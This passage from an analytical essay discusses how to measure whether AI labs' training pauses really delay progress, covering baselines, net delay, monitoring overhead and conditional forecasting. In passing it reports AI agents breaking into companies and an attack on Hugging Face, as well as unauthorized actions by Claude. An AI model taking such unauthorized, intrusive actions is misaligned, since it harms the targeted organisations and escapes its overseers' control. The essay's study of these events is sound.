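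Anthropic's 14-day wait starts when it finishes training a model, so an evaluator doesn't need a planned date to measure it. With access to Anthropic's computers, the evaluator could check whether anyone used the model for capability research in those two weeks. Safety and security work is exempt, which gives researchers a reason to relabel other projects as safety or security work. The evaluator would still struggle to tell how many of the 14 days were additional, since a company might spend the first week testing a new model anyway.

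### Work that carries on during a pause

OpenAI continued smaller-scale training while its largest run was on hold. It said this was to study how the models behaved and to test its safeguards, but such experiments can also teach a company how to train its next model better. That would make up some of the lost time:

net delay = delay in starting − time saved later because of the delay

Suppose a training run that normally takes 12 weeks starts six weeks late. In the meantime, the company uses the idle chips for small experiments that shorten the run by 20%, to 9.6 weeks, so the model is only 3.6 weeks late. If the company would have done the same experiments before the run anyway, the model is still six weeks late.

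A pause can also slow research by more than its length suggests if staff have to change jobs. In November, Anthropic moved more than 100 extra employees to safety and security. They made up only about 2% of its September headcount, which was roughly 5,300 according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but they included some of its senior technical leaders. During an earlier pause in the summer, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before going back. Criteria like these make it possible to check whether a pause ended because the work was finished or because the company was no longer willing to wait.

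A pause delays more progress when research is moving faster. According to Tech Trenches, METR spent August to October inside Anthropic and estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a six-week pause delays as much progress as a twelve-week pause would have before.

The continuing burden of OpenAI's new monitoring may matter more than the pause. OpenAI says the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs. If monitored work makes up half of a ten-week training run and the company has no spare chips, the run takes eleven weeks. Two such runs would lose as much time as the August pause, and every later run would add to the delay. The baseline for monitoring is also easier to establish than the baseline for the pause, because OpenAI has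 records of how much monitoring it did before July.

A company that shelves a model can lose less than it seems to. OpenAI plans to keep refining the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra, and that work could help shape later versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. If an improved version comes out in December, customers will have waited two months and OpenAI will have lost little of its research.

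### Google and Meta

Google and Meta may be examples of companies that faced the same pressures and didn't pause training. One of Meta's Muse models broke into another company during a security test that Meta said was misconfigured. In September, Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. Neither company seems to have announced a halt in training like OpenAI's, which suggests that a break-in isn't always enough to cause one.

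But the incidents were less serious. Google described guessed or exposed passwords, whereas hundreds of OpenAI agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The outcome is also hard to compare, because a company can hold back a training run without telling anyone. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta had delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, so it would be wrong to count Meta as a company that didn't slow down.

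Four companies are also too few to show which traits matter for pausing. If exactly two of them pause, there are only six possible pairs, so any trait that exactly two of the companies share has a one-in-six chance of matching the pattern by luck. OpenAI and Anthropic share many traits that Google and Meta lack. Both endorsed the employees' letter, neither had listed its shares by the summer, and neither has a large older business to fund it.

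Pauses also affect rivals. After OpenAI slowed down in August, an analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) said that Anthropic would probably reach human-level AI first if it didn't pause too, which gives a rival a reason to speed up. Heath thought OpenAI's pause put pressure on Anthropic to explain what would make it slow down. If Google sped up because OpenAI had paused, comparing the two companies would exaggerate the effect of the pressure on OpenAI, just as a conservation project looks more effective than it is when loggers move to the comparison forest.

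Google disclosed the May break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. If its managers knew about them in May, its records from the next four months would show how a company responds to a break-in that almost nobody outside it knows about.

### Forecasting the pause beforehand

Before the pressure arrives, outsiders can also record a baseline by forecasting what a company will do. If forecasters had said in June that OpenAI had a 5% chance of pausing any major training run by September, the August pause would suggest that something important had changed since June. It wouldn't show what had changed, and an unlikely pause could still have happened without any important change. An evaluator would need many forecasts to check whether events the forecasters gave a 5% chance happened about 5% of the time.

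Forecasters could instead predict how many weeks late a training run will start. If they expected a delay of one to four weeks and the run started eight weeks late, four to seven weeks of the delay would be unexpected. This corrects for ordinary delays, and the forecasters have less reason than the company to exaggerate.

A company's own statements aren't always a good guide to what it does. From the October share filing, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators but wouldn't otherwise slow down unless the rest of the industry did. That conclusion implies a baseline of no delay, yet Anthropic disclosed the pretraining delay in the same filing.

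Forecasts of what would have happened under different conditions are harder to check, because those conditions never occurred. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, held tournaments in this kind of counterfactual forecasting through a programme called FOCUS. The tournaments used simulated worlds, including the strategy game Civilization V, so that the organisers could change one condition and replay the simulation. Suppose a city falls in the original game, and forecasters have to estimate how likely it would have been to fall if its ruler had built a wall. If the city falls in 30 of 100 replays with the wall, a forecast of 35% is more accurate than one of 70%.

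These tournaments test forecasters on questions with known answers, as the placebo forests did for matching methods. They can identify people who reason well about alternatives and expose habits that lead others to wrong answers. But a game's rules stay the same each time, and nobody can replay August 2026 without the Hugging Face break-in, so a good score is only modest evidence that someone can say what OpenAI would have done.

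A forecast may also already reflect the expected pressure. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a government inquiry, and a company has a 60% chance of pausing if the inquiry happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. A good forecaster will put the chance of a pause at 35%. If the inquiry then begins, an evaluator who compares the new 60% with the old 35% will credit the inquiry with adding 25 percentage points, when it added 50. The correct baseline is 10%, so evaluators need to ask forecasters in advance how likely a pause would be without an inquiry.

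### A law that predicts pauses without causing them

Questions of this kind, called conditional forecasts, solve the last problem but can create a worse one. Suppose forecasters must estimate how likely a company is to pause training if a safety law passes and if it doesn't. They believe there is a 50% chance of a serious AI incident. After an incident, a law has an 80% chance of passing and the company has a 70% chance of pausing. Without an incident, the chances are 20% and 10%. The law itself has no effect on whether the company pauses.

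Here is what they would expect in 1,000 possible futures:

| | Futures | Futures with a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Incident, law passes | 400 | 280 |
| Incident, no law | 100 | 70 |
| No incident, law passes | 100 | 10 |
| No incident, no law | 400 | 40 |

The law passes in 500 futures, and the company pauses in 290 of them, or 58%. In the 500 futures without the law, it pauses in 110, or 22%. So the forecasters should say that a pause is 36 percentage points more likely if the law passes. That forecast is accurate, but none of the difference is an effect of the law. The incident causes both the law and the pause, and it is more likely to have happened in futures where the law passes.

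The real effect appears when the incident stays the same. After an incident the company pauses 70% of the time with or without the law, and otherwise it pauses 10% of the time with or without the law. To combine these figures, an evaluator has to give the incident the same weight on both sides:

chance of a pause = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4

The answer is 40% whether or not the law passes, so the law has no effect. The misleading comparison weights the incident at 80% when there is a law and 20% when there isn't.

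Conditional forecasts can also make a useful law look harmful, because legislators may be more likely to act when companies are careless. Suppose companies are equally likely to be careless or careful, and a law has an 80% chance of passing if they are careless and a 20% chance if they are careful. Without a law, careless companies pause 10% of the time and careful ones 70%. The law raises both figures by 20 percentage points. The chance of a pause is then 42% if the law passes (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) and 58% if it doesn't (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7). The law therefore seems to reduce the chance of a pause by 16 points, even though it raises it by 20.

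Forecasters can avoid the first mistake by answering four questions instead of two, one for each row of the table, if incidents are the only thing that affects both the law and the pause. But elections, public opinion and a rival's new model could also affect both, and each one doubles the number of questions. Forecasters can ask fewer questions by comparing what would happen if the law passed by one vote with what would happen if it failed by one vote. Those two futures should be alike in most other ways, like the farmers who narrowly won or lost the conservation auctions. A funder can do better still by choosing between equally promising grant applications by lottery and asking for forecasts of what each company will do if it wins and if it loses.
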